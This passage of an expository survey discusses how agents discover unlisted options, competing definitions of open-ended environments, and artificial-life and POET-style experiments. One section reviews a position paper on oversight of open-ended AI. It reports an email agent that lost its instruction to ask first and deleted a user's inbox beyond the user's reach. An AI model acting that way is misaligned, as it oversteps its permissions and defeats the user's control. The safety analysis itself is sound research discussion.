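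The chance that exploring succeeds can change with each attempt. For someone looking for the power button on a new phone, the chance rises with every spot they rule out. For a mathematician looking for a proof, it may fall, because each failure suggests that no proof exists. If the agent tries actions at random from a fixed collection, the chance stays the same.

Let D(t) be the probability that an agent finds a missing action on attempt t, if one remains and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit, the agent can learn to do nearly as well as if it had known every action from the start. They also prove that if the sum stays finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this.

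They give an example with a single missing action. The agent knows that it exists and how much it pays, but not what it is. The chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The probability that the agent still hasn't found it is then

- 3/4 after one attempt,
- 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after two,
- 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8 after three,

and in general (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) after t attempts. This gets ever closer to 1/2 but never falls below it, so even an agent that explores forever has only an even chance of finding the action.

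If the chances of success on successive attempts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the probability that all of the first t attempts fail is 1/(t + 1). Ninety-nine attempts therefore give a 99% chance of at least one success. The chances also shrink in the first example, but too quickly for their sum to grow without limit.

An agent can use the same mathematics to decide when to stop looking for missing actions. If there are any and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one, 461 attempts in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time. The agent doesn't need to know how many actions there are, but it does need to know D, the chance that an attempt finds a missing one. Halpern and colleagues treat D as the agent's own estimate and supply it as an input. This is reasonable for someone pressing every part of a phone, but much harder to justify for a mathematician,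 who would have to know how likely they are to have an idea they can't yet describe.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that some options can't be listed at all. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks for all the uses of a screwdriver. A person can turn a screw with it, open a can of paint, stab someone or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. He argues as follows:

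1. The number of uses is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. Therefore, no procedure can list all the uses or, in general, search for a new one.

The second premise doesn't support the conclusion. In computability theory, a procedure lists a set if it eventually prints every member and nothing else. Under the definition in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), it can print the members in any order and repeat them. Descriptions of uses are also easy to put in order. A computer can print every string of letters and spaces, first by length and then alphabetically. "Wedge open a door" has 17 characters, so it appears after about 2 × 10²⁴ strings. Reaching it would take about 60 million years at a billion strings a second, but every use that someone can describe in a finite number of words is somewhere on the list.

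The first premise is ambiguous. If "indefinite" means infinite, that doesn't prevent listing the uses, since a procedure can list the whole numbers. It might instead mean that nobody has said what counts as a separate use. For example, opening a can of red paint and opening a can of blue paint could be one use or two. In that case the uses can't be listed because the question is vague, not because of any limit on algorithms.

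The list of strings provides no way to pick out the uses that work. Halpern and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they observe that every proof technique is, in principle, among all possible English texts, but mathematicians are looking for the few good ones.

*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) describes *dovetailing*, a technique that would let a computer pick out the working uses if every one of them would eventually pass some mechanical test. The computer runs one step of the first test, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on. A test that never finishes can't hold up the others, and the computer prints each use as soon as it passes. So the lack of a natural order doesn't rule out a list of only the working uses.

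But nobody could ever tell that such a list was complete. A use that hasn't appeared may be impossible, or its test may still be running. Settling every case would also require a procedure that lists all the failures, and by Rice's theorem no pair of procedures can list both the successes and the failures for most questions about what programs do. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous use needs the list of failures more than the list of successes.

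A computer also can't test whether people will rent a fishing spear, because that depends on fish, neighbours and some way of sharing the catch. Opening a can of paint became a use of the screwdriver only once somebody sold paint in cans. An earlier list of strings would have contained the words for this use, but its readers couldn't have tested them, just as the 10th-century builder couldn't have recognised an air conditioner from its blueprint. This is a better argument than the one about order, because it explains why a person with the complete list of strings still wouldn't know what a screwdriver can do.

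Kauffman is mainly concerned with evolution. A part of a bacterium may happen to help it survive in a new way, as a screwdriver may happen to open a can. If the bacterium's descendants inherit the change, natural selection can preserve it, and the new use affects which later changes will be helpful. Kauffman contrasts this with billiards, where a physicist can specify every possible position and momentum of the balls before the game begins, and then apply the laws of motion. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody can specify the possible functions of living things in advance, so nobody can write such laws for evolution.

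Biologists could list the possible proteins, but the list would not include their functions, which depend on the organism and its surroundings. Kauffman defines a part's function as whatever it does that helps keep the organism in existence, so the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. This argument is more persuasive than Longo and colleagues' other one, which is about the number of proteins. There are 20 common amino acids, so there are 20²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. Longo and colleagues argue that the universe could not make them all in 10³⁹ times its present age, so which ones ever exist depends on history. This only shows that the list is too long to work through, as in chess.

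Kauffman and Roli (2024) still maintain that no law determines the course of evolution, which is a much larger claim than the screwdriver argument can establish. To prove even that no procedure lists the working uses, they would need a precise definition of "use" and a proof like Turing's for the halting problem, and the argument includes neither.

The claim that no procedure can search for a new use is also too strong, at least if finding some new uses is enough. By testing circuits on a real chip, Thompson's genetic algorithm found uses for the chip's cells that no engineer had thought of. Kauffman could reply that the discovery depended on physics as well as the algorithm, but a search doesn't have to work from a description alone, and it can find something new without listing everything.

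### Allowing for "something else"

A decision maker who suspects that their list is incomplete can set aside some probability for "something else". Schipper studies rules for doing this when a person repeatedly samples from the same source. Suppose they have made T draws and found k different kinds of object. One rule gives the next draw a probability of

(αk + θ)/(T + θ)

of being a new kind. The number θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty makes them expect more. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, someone who has found four kinds in ten draws gives a fifth kind a probability of 3/11, or about 27%. If all ten draws had been of the same kind, the figure would be about 14%.

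The person doesn't need to know what the new kind will be. But to use the figure, the cook would have to add a column headed "something else" to Savage's table and fill in what each option would lead to. Breaking the egg into a saucer might help, make no difference or make things worse, depending on what the "something else" is.

The cook can still decide if there is a limit to how much is at stake. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 100, and that "something else" has a probability of 5%. Then "something else" can change the comparison between two options by at most 5 points. An option that is 10 points better in the listed states, which have the other 95%, keeps a lead of 9.5 points and remains the better choice whatever "something else" turns out to be. A lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.9, which "something else" could easily reverse. Without a limit on the stakes, even a small probability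 of "something else" could reverse any lead.

Some precautions work even against dangers that nobody has identified. An airline that keeps screwdrivers out of the cabin prevents passengers from misusing them there, even in ways that nobody has listed. In Piermont's example, the patient has to buy separate insurance for each disease, so can't insure against one that nobody has described. A policy that paid for treating any illness would cover it. But a doctor who gives an unknown disease a 10% probability still doesn't know which drug to prescribe for it.

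## Definitions of an open-ended environment

An *open-ended* system or environment keeps producing surprises, the outcomes that someone would cover by setting aside a probability for "something else." Researchers who simulate evolution popularized the term, and AI researchers have since adopted it, often without defining it. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used "open-ended learning" in 2022, but found very few attempts to define it. Existing definitions differ on what an open-ended system must never run out of.

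### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. The system is open-ended for this observer if its products are both novel and learnable.

One of their examples is a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. After reading the first t papers, the student tries to predict paper T. Let L(t, T) be the student's average error. The two conditions are:

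- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the student stops reading, there will always be a later paper that is even harder to predict.
- *Learnability*: for all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). The more papers the student has read, the easier it is to predict any given later one.

A simple formula that meets both conditions is L(t, T) = T − t, where every unread paper, up to and including the one in question, adds one unit of error:

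| | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 paper | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After 2 papers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After 3 papers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty test. A viewer can learn how often each shade occurs, so the errors shrink down the columns for a while. But no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so the errors stay level along the rows. The television fails the learnability test if somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, each with its own kind of noise. Every switch may surprise the viewer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the errors no longer shrink down the columns.

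The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues describe a machine that designs aircraft. A human engineering student would find the designs both novel and learnable. A mouse might find them novel but could never learn from them, and an alien expert would understand them all and find nothing new. The observer also decides which errors count, so a student reading a laboratory's papers can ignore the font and care only about the methods. But the observer must decide this before seeing the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, make up a more interesting series, and credit the laboratory with it.

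Nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended for about a month.

### Something new, sooner or later

Sigaud and colleagues require much less. They call a process open-ended if, no matter how long it has run, it will still produce something new to the observer, whether or not the observer learns anything from it.

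Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because however many it has produced, the definition guarantees another one later. Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on meets this definition but not that of Hughes and colleagues, because anyone who has spotted the rule can predict every later number perfectly.

Hughes and colleagues mention television noise as a case that their definition can exclude but a looser one might include. Strictly, a real screen fails both definitions because it can show only finitely many pictures. But even a black-and-white screen of ten by ten dots has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible pictures, and showing them all at fifty a second would take about 8 × 10²⁰ years.

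Sigaud and colleagues accept that counting is a trivial case. They also give the example of a robot that has to travel at higher and higher speeds, approaching its top speed without ever reaching it. To exclude such cases, they suggest a more demanding observer, or a process that keeps producing new kinds of goals as well as new goals of the same kind. They acknowledge that an agent can meet their definition without getting better at anything.

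No finite test can show that a process meets the definition. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting how many new goals an agent has found and extrapolating the curve. They consider the agent open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, rather than levelling off. This is a reasonable guess at best, since a curve that is still rising may level off later.

### Information an agent can use

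Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without ever performing better, so they base their own definition on reward. Roughly, they call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving in it but needs more and more information to do so.

In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", an agent chooses an action A in each round and receives a reward. The reward depends on the action, on chance, and on some facts about the environment, θ, that the agent does not know at the start. Only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

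The *bit-equivalent* of a reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to expect at least ρ:

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with expected reward at least ρ.

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is usually the minimum. I(θ; A) is the *mutual information* between the environment θ and the action A, or how much an onlooker could learn about θ, on average, by seeing the agent's action. Zhu and Van Roy measure it with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

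Suppose one of eight identical boxes contains a prize worth 1. An agent that picks a box blindly expects a reward of 1/8, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To be sure of the prize, the agent must know which box holds it, which takes log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, or three bits, of information.

Zhu and Van Roy judge a whole environment by taking the expected reward in each of the first T rounds, finding its bit-equivalent, and averaging the results. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T.

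An environment with a finite set of actions cannot be open-ended. Specifying one of |A| actions takes at most log |A| nats, so no reward can have a higher bit-equivalent than that. For example, an agent choosing among eight boxes never needs more than three bits, even if it learns far more. If each box contained a random amount of money, measured to infinitely many decimal places, a single look inside would provide infinite information, but almost none of it would help the agent choose a box.

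Having infinitely many actions does not necessarily help. A gambler facing an endless row of slot machines, whose average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, can try at most T machines in T rounds. Somebody who always played the best of these machines would do at least as well as the gambler. If the machines are numbered in the order the gambler tried them, naming the best one takes at most log₂ T bits. This limit grows only logarithmically, from about 20 bits after a million rounds to about 30 after a billion. When the gambler switches to a better machine, everything they knew about their old favourite stops being useful.

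### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy avoid this limit by letting the values of discoveries add up. In their *insatiable linear bandit*, an action is any finite selection from an infinite list of items. The reward is the sum of the selected items' values, plus noise. The values are independent and normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1.

Take a single item. An agent that includes it without knowing its value loses 1 on average. But about 16% of the items have a positive value. If the agent learns the value first and includes the item only when the value is positive, its average gain is

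φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083,

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(−1) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below −1. If one trial were enough to reveal the value, a trial would cost 1 on average and then bring in 0.083 a round, so it would pay for itself after about 12 rounds. The noise makes this take longer.

An agent that knows 100 items can expect a reward of about 8.3 a round, and one that knows 1,000 about 83. There are always more items to learn about, and what the agent has already learned stays useful. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so a reward of 8.3 requires at least about 17. Knowing which of the 100 items are positive is enough to get this reward and amounts to about 44 nats, so the bit-equivalent of 8.3 lies between 17 and 44 nats. The information needed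 grows roughly in proportion to the reward.

Not every agent can take advantage of this. An agent using *Thompson sampling*, a standard method, makes a random guess at the unknown values based on what it has learned so far, then acts as if the guess were right. In this environment, it would guess that infinitely many untried items were positive and try to include them all. The average value of those items is still −1, so the more of them the agent considers, the more it loses. An agent that considers only the first M items avoids these losses, but it has only 2ᴹ possible selections, so its bit-equivalent cannot exceed M log 2.

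The successful agent starts with a short stretch of the list and extends it over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, considering a number of items proportional to the length of each period. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this agent's expected reward eventually grows in proportion to time, and its average bit-equivalent grows with it, so the environment is open-ended.

### Open-ended environments and rich domains

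A rich domain is one that we can neither search nor easily bound. Chess is impossible to search, but it is not open-ended in Zhu and Van Roy's sense. Their definition covers only bandits, so applying it to chess requires treating a whole game as one round and a complete strategy as one action. Chess has finitely many strategies, so the bit-equivalent is bounded.

The cap is far too high to be useful in practice. A player with only two possible moves in each of 10⁴⁰ positions would have 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰ strategies, so the cap would be 10⁴⁰ bits. An agent that gained a billion useful bits a second would take about 3 × 10²³ years to reach it.

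The bit-equivalent also doesn't count the computation needed to find a strategy. A perfect chess strategy follows from the rules alone, so its bit-equivalent is zero. The measure therefore works much better for the 10th-century builder, who lacked facts about physics, than for a chess player, who lacks only time to calculate.

Go is open-ended by one definition but not by the others. Hughes and colleagues consider the sequence of strategies that the Go program AlphaGo produced during training. Human experts did not expect its moves and could improve by studying them, yet AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat the experts, so to them it was open-ended. An observer who already knew perfect play would never have found it novel. Because Go has finitely many strategies, new ones must eventually run out, so it does not meet the definition of Sigaud and colleagues.

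The insatiable linear bandit suggests that open-endedness is not enough to make an agent's options impossible to list. Each action is a selection of items, which can be written as a binary number with a 1 for each item included, so that 101 stands for the first and third items. Counting up in binary will eventually list every possible action. But nobody can pick out the best actions in advance, because the values of untried items are unknown, so the environment meets Yudkowsky's search condition.

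An open-ended environment need not meet the bound condition. Zhu and Van Roy prove that after t rounds in their example environment, no agent, however clever, can expect a reward of more than t in the next round. They also describe a version that is still open-ended but whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1. Each time an agent's expected reward gains a nine, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, their lower bound on the information it needs rises by about 4.6 nats. Someone who worries only about rewards above 1 can ignore everything the agent might discover in this version. Similarly, the robot whose speeds approach its maximum never runs out of new speeds, but we know it will never exceed that maximum.

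Open-endedness is not necessary for unlistable options either. Chess shows this for the definitions that require infinitely many products. The mouse is a better example for Hughes and colleagues' definition. A strongly uncontainable agent uses facts we do not know, and if it were so far ahead of us that we could not learn from its strategies even after seeing them, it would not be open-ended for us. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence, and warn that such a system might also be unsafe.

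A system can also be dangerous without producing anything new over time. Dullien's server runs the same code every day, but an attacker needs only one exploit its designers missed.

Watching an open-ended system for a long time does not produce a complete list of options. In 2023, researchers searched for strategies that would beat Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found some simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had discovered a long series of superhuman strategies without learning to defend against the ones the researchers found. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability offer "no guarantee of coverage".

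### Does novelty make an AI system unsafe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, use Hughes and colleagues' definition to argue that open-ended AI systems pose a special safety problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. At time t, an overseer has some model of what the system will produce.
2. Because the system is open-ended, there will always be later products that this model predicts less well.
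3. The overseer therefore cannot foresee which later products will be harmful.

Suppose the system makes scientific discoveries. An overseer estimates the expected harm from the next discovery and approves the system if the estimate is below some limit. The next hundred discoveries may be harmless, but a later one might help somebody make a dangerous biological agent. The approval was correct for the discoveries the overseer could foresee, but it does not cover this one. Sheth and colleagues add that overseers can at least predict that a system with a fixed reward will tend to do whatever earns more reward. Deep Blue's programmers made the same kind of prediction when they expected it to win, although they didn't know which moves it would make.

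The third step follows from the second only if harm is related to unpredictability. A program that writes increasingly strange poems may be as unpredictable as one that designs new molecules, but it is much less likely to harm anyone. Sheth and colleagues define harm separately from prediction error. They accept that some novel products may be benign, and that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will come to act against human values. An overseer may also be able to limit harm without predicting anything, as with the bandit whose rewards cannot exceed 1.

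The second step also assumes that the overseer stops learning at time t. A real overseer can keep watching, and learnability guarantees that this makes any given later product easier to predict, but the overseer may still fall behind. For example, if the errors follow L(t, T) = T² − t², the system is both novel and learnable. The error on the next product is then (t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1, which grows with t even if the overseer never stops watching.

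Sheth and colleagues cite as a warning an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that had access to a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, it compressed the contents and lost this instruction. It then began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The incident shows how a safeguard can fail during a long task, but it is a poor example of danger from novelty because any list of what an email agent can do would include deleting emails.

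Sheth and colleagues suggest several remedies, including limits on what a system can do in the real world and rules that keep its exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. The second remedy requires a measure of closeness that reflects differences in harm, which may be hard to find. For example, in the faster version of Dullien's server, a state in which everyone's secrets were secure differed by a single bit from one in which they leaked.

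## Experiments on which environments keep producing novelty

Researchers in *artificial life*, the imitation of living processes in computers and other artificial systems, have been trying to build an open-ended environment for decades. According to *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, most of their evolving systems soon stop producing anything of a new kind. Researchers have run several experiments to find features of an environment that delay or prevent this.

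### Cellular automata with changing rules

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, used very simple worlds called *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells, either 0 or 1, that all update at once. Here the ends of the row are joined to make a ring. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a rule must give an output for each of the eight possible triplets, from 111 down to 000. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, each numbered by reading its eight outputs in that order as a binary number. Rule 30, for example, is 00011110.

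A row of w cells has 2ʷ possible states, so under a fixed rule it must, like any computer with a fixed memory and no new input, start repeating itself within 2ʷ steps. Adams and colleagues let something outside the row change its rule. They call the row the organism and the outside influence its environment, and they count a run as open-ended if the organism passes two tests:

- *Unbounded evolution*: its sequence of states, or of rules, continues for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating.
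- *Innovation*: no isolated row of the same width, following one fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

For example, if 001 turns into 010 at one point and into 100 later on, no fixed rule can be responsible.

They compared three kinds of organism:

- *State-dependent*: the environment is a second row with a fixed rule. Whenever a triplet is at least as common in the organism as in the environment, the organism's rule changes its answer for that triplet.
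- *Externally driven*: the environment is a row of eight cells with a fixed rule. Its eight values at each step become the organism's next rule.
- *Random*: each of the rule's eight answers flips with probability 1/2 at every step.

Suppose a state-dependent organism follows Rule 30, and 101 is the only triplet common enough to trigger a change. The third digit of the rule's binary form flips from 0 to 1, which gives 00111110, or Rule 62.

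The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that passed both tests.

| Width of organism | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

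Isolated rows with a fixed rule score 0% at every width by construction, because both tests are defined by what such rows cannot do. The innovation test is easy to pass once the rule can change. More than 99% of the externally driven and random organisms passed it, so nearly all the differences in the table come from the first test.

The name "unbounded" overstates what that test shows. A state-dependent organism of width 7 has 128 states and 256 possible rules, and an environment of the same width has another 128 states. Together they have 128 × 256 × 128 ≈ 4.2 million combinations, so the whole system must repeat within that many steps. The organism passes if it takes more than 128 steps to repeat. A wider environment adds more combinations, which helps explain why it produces more open-ended runs.

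Adams and colleagues favour the state-dependent kind because its results decline least as the organism grows. The externally driven kind does best at width 3, but they found no open-ended runs of it at width 8 or above. Its environment always has eight cells and so must repeat within 256 steps, while the first test gets twice as hard with every cell added to the organism. They argue that a wider environment would not fit because a rule has exactly eight digits. This seems to be a limit of their example, since an organism could take its rule from eight cells of a much longer row.

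The tabulated results cover only widths 3 to 7, and even the best state-dependent results fall from 28.14% to 5.34%. The decline is slow between widths 6 and 7, but two points are not enough to predict the result at width 100.

In a follow-up, *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two rows of width 3 change each other's rules. No runs were open-ended when each row's rule depended only on the other row's state, or on the states of both. Some were open-ended when the program randomly chose at each step which states the rule would depend on. But at width 3 a row only has to go more than eight steps without repeating itself, which random choices can easily achieve, so the lack of repetition may mean little, as with television noise.

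### Creatures that become scenery

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any world must meet for evolution in it to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet a *minimal criterion*, a task that is not trivial, before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion. On Earth, for instance, there could be no giraffes until there were trees.
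3. Individuals themselves determine how and where they interact with the world.
4. Their size and complexity have no limit in principle.

They built a simulated world called Chromaria to test such conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre of a white square with a coloured border. A neural network steers each creature using the colours it senses and the direction it is facing. To reproduce, a creature must travel to a place whose colours roughly match its own and plant itself there. Its body then stays there for the rest of the run, so later creatures can plant themselves on it if their colours match. Creatures do not compete, and every creature that plants itself successfully eventually has offspring.

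Soros and Stanley removed the second condition by making the creatures unable to sense one another, which left only the border and the white background as places to plant. They ran ten ordinary worlds and ten altered ones, each for 50,000 reproductions. In every ordinary world, the creatures spread inwards from the border and developed new colours, but the altered worlds stagnated. The variance in the creatures' positions measures how varied their journeys were. With a cyan and blue border, it averaged 1,273 in the ordinary worlds and 380 in the altered ones. With a magenta and blue border, the averages were 1,579 and 625.

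This result is not surprising, because the change took away almost every new place where a creature could plant. Soros and Stanley say that the outcome makes sense, and present the experiment mainly as a way of testing such conditions. The experiment shows that Chromaria needs the second condition, but other worlds might produce novelty in some other way. It also doesn't show that the ordinary worlds would never stagnate, since it covers only 50,000 reproductions.

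Soros, Cheney and Stanley followed up on the first condition in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. They varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground, in 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each. To measure variety, they divided the possible colour mixtures into 216 bins and counted how many the breeding creatures filled during a run.

| Required match | Bins filled, on average | What happened |
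|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 178.5 | Steady change |
| 75% | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None; every creature reproduces | 216 | Creatures eventually stopped planting |

Without a criterion, creatures that never planted had as many offspring as those that did, so nothing preserved the ability to plant. No new bodies appeared, and the visible world stopped changing. The breeding creatures still filled every colour bin, so whether this world stagnated depends on whether an observer is interested in colours or behaviour. Soros and colleagues conclude that a criterion is necessary. This is reasonable if novelty has to include useful behaviour, but it would not follow if new colours were enough.

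### Three kinds of novelty

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, offers a way to make such disagreements more precise. He imagines an observer who has a model of a system, built from certain concepts, and distinguishes three kinds of novelty:

- *Exploratory* novelty fits the model as it stands. In a simulation of walking creatures, an example would be a leg of a new length.
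- *Expansive* novelty requires a new model but no new concepts. If creatures had only slithered before, the first legs might be an example, because the observer already had the concept of moving along the ground.
- *Transformational* novelty requires a new concept. Flight would be an example if the observer had only thought about movement on the ground.

Exploratory novelty can continue for longer than the universe will last if there are enough combinations to try, as in chess. But it produces only things that the observer could in principle have listed. The other two kinds produce something that was missing from the list.

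Taylor argues that the laws of physics and chemistry always allowed the extra possibilities in nature, and that organisms evolved ways to use them. An observer who counts these possibilities as new is adding what their model had left out. The 10th-century builder's list of ways to cool a house was incomplete in the same way.

Evolution can reach such possibilities in one way by selecting a component for one physical property and later using another. Taylor calls such a component a *transdomain bridge* if the second use belongs to a different domain, such as electricity instead of mechanics. In his example, two cogwheels turn together. If somebody adds a rod that strikes a metal sheet once per turn, the machine makes a regular sound. An observer who had described only the machine's movements would need a new concept to describe the sound.

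Most simulated components have only the properties a programmer gave them. Taylor says the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems have come from physical devices. He cites Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, whose copper tracks also served as an aerial. Kauffman's screwdriver likewise has many uses because physical objects have properties that nobody designed into them.

New functions can also come from combining components. Joining simple computer instructions can produce a program that does something none of them does alone, whereas joining batteries end to end only gives more of the voltage that each already provided. Taylor also suggests that a simulation could gain new possibilities by connecting to the Internet, where trading programs, for example, might discover and use data sources that their designers had not supplied.

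This account fits the evolved circuits well, but Taylor calls his suggestions about expansive and transformational novelty tentative and did not test them. The classification also depends on the observer's concepts. Someone who knew about aerials might have classed the evolved radio as only expansive, or even exploratory.

### Obstacle courses that generate more obstacle courses

In machine learning, an agent usually learns in a fixed environment, and once it succeeds, it has nothing more to learn there. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) creates new environments as its agents improve. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the original algorithm and presents a more capable version.

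POET trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. It usually starts with a trivial course and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards the results that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries copies of the walkers on other courses, and replaces any walker that a copy outperforms.

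The third step matters because skills learned on one course may help on another. Wang and colleagues took courses that their walkers had solved late in a run and trained new walkers directly on them, using the same amount of computation. The new walkers did much worse, even when the researchers started with flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles to full height. Someone who tried only direct training would have thought some courses were out of reach, even though walkers could solve them by a less direct route.

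Wang and colleagues measure progress with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It counts the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that some walker later solves. In the original POET, ANNECS stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. A few numbers specified each course, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps, so POET gradually ran out of new challenges.

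In Enhanced POET, a small neural network sets the height of the ground at each point. The network can grow, so in theory it can produce any landscape. Enhanced POET also has a more general measure of novelty, which treats two landscapes as different if the walkers rank differently on them. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps.

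Enhanced POET's count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, or about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds, which the researchers attribute to harder courses needing more training. This is good evidence that Enhanced POET keeps producing novelty for longer than the original, but weaker evidence about why, because the landscapes, the measure of novelty and the rule for transferring walkers all changed at once.

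Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to run out of novelty eventually, because a walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain. They suggest that the procedure might continue indefinitely in a domain without such limits. In Taylor's terms, a new landscape is probably an exploratory novelty, since the designers already had the concept of uneven ground.

### Environments written by language models

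A language model can write the program for a whole environment, so designers no longer have to choose a single type of obstacle in advance. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that does this and filters the results using a model's judgement of what people find interesting. An adapted ANNECS count rose significantly higher in this system than in versions without the filter or without an archive of earlier tasks. The count kept rising until the researchers' budget ran out, so nobody knows whether it would have levelled off later. The result also depends on the model's judgement, which may not match a human observer's.

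More recent systems also make the environments respond to the agent. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026), language models write both the environments and the programs that control the agent. The process is set up as a game in which one side looks for environments that expose the agent's weaknesses and the other improves the agent. *COvolve* combines several control programs to keep the agent from forgetting how to handle earlier environments. It reports increasingly complex environments in simulated driving, mazes and geometric navigation. But environments can become more complex without producing unlimited novelty, since a maze can get harder just by getting bigger.

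*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that leading models consistently solve many of their training environments. Terminal agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The method makes each generation of environments harder than the last by using less familiar scenarios, rarer skills and longer tasks. Unlike *COvolve*, it does not need to run the agent to find its weaknesses. The paper reports that its environments remain useful for training longer than those made by methods that do run the agent. This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that the environments would remain useful indefinitely.

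The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual shift from fixed environments to ones that change with the agent, for example by adding new tools and ways of interacting. If an agent can combine each new tool with all the earlier ones, a list of its options will need revising every time the environment changes.

### Features that recur

Three features recur in this work. The first is openness to a larger environment, which helped the state-dependent automata and is why Taylor suggests connecting simulations to the Internet. The second is that what a system produces becomes part of the environment for what it produces later. Chromaria's creatures plant themselves on earlier bodies, and POET makes new courses by changing ones its walkers already do well on. The third is components with many properties, such as the copper tracks in the evolved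 radio.

There is only weak evidence that any of these conditions is necessary. Removing a feature from one world can show that this world depends on it, but not that every open-ended world must have it. Chromaria's experiments tested only two of Soros and Stanley's four conditions. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* proposes a different list: robust reproduction, a medium that allows practically unlimited diversity, offspring that can be more complex than their parents, mutations that lead to other viable individuals, and a continuing drive to evolve. It claims that these five are both necessary and sufficient, but supports this with arguments from biology and earlier simulations, not with a system that has all five and never stagnates.

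In their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report considerable agreement about what open-ended evolution looks like, but less about what it requires. They also summarise Bedau's argument that the field has relatively few model examples. Without more of them, researchers cannot easily tell which features open-ended systems must share and which they share because their designers all took ideas from life on Earth.

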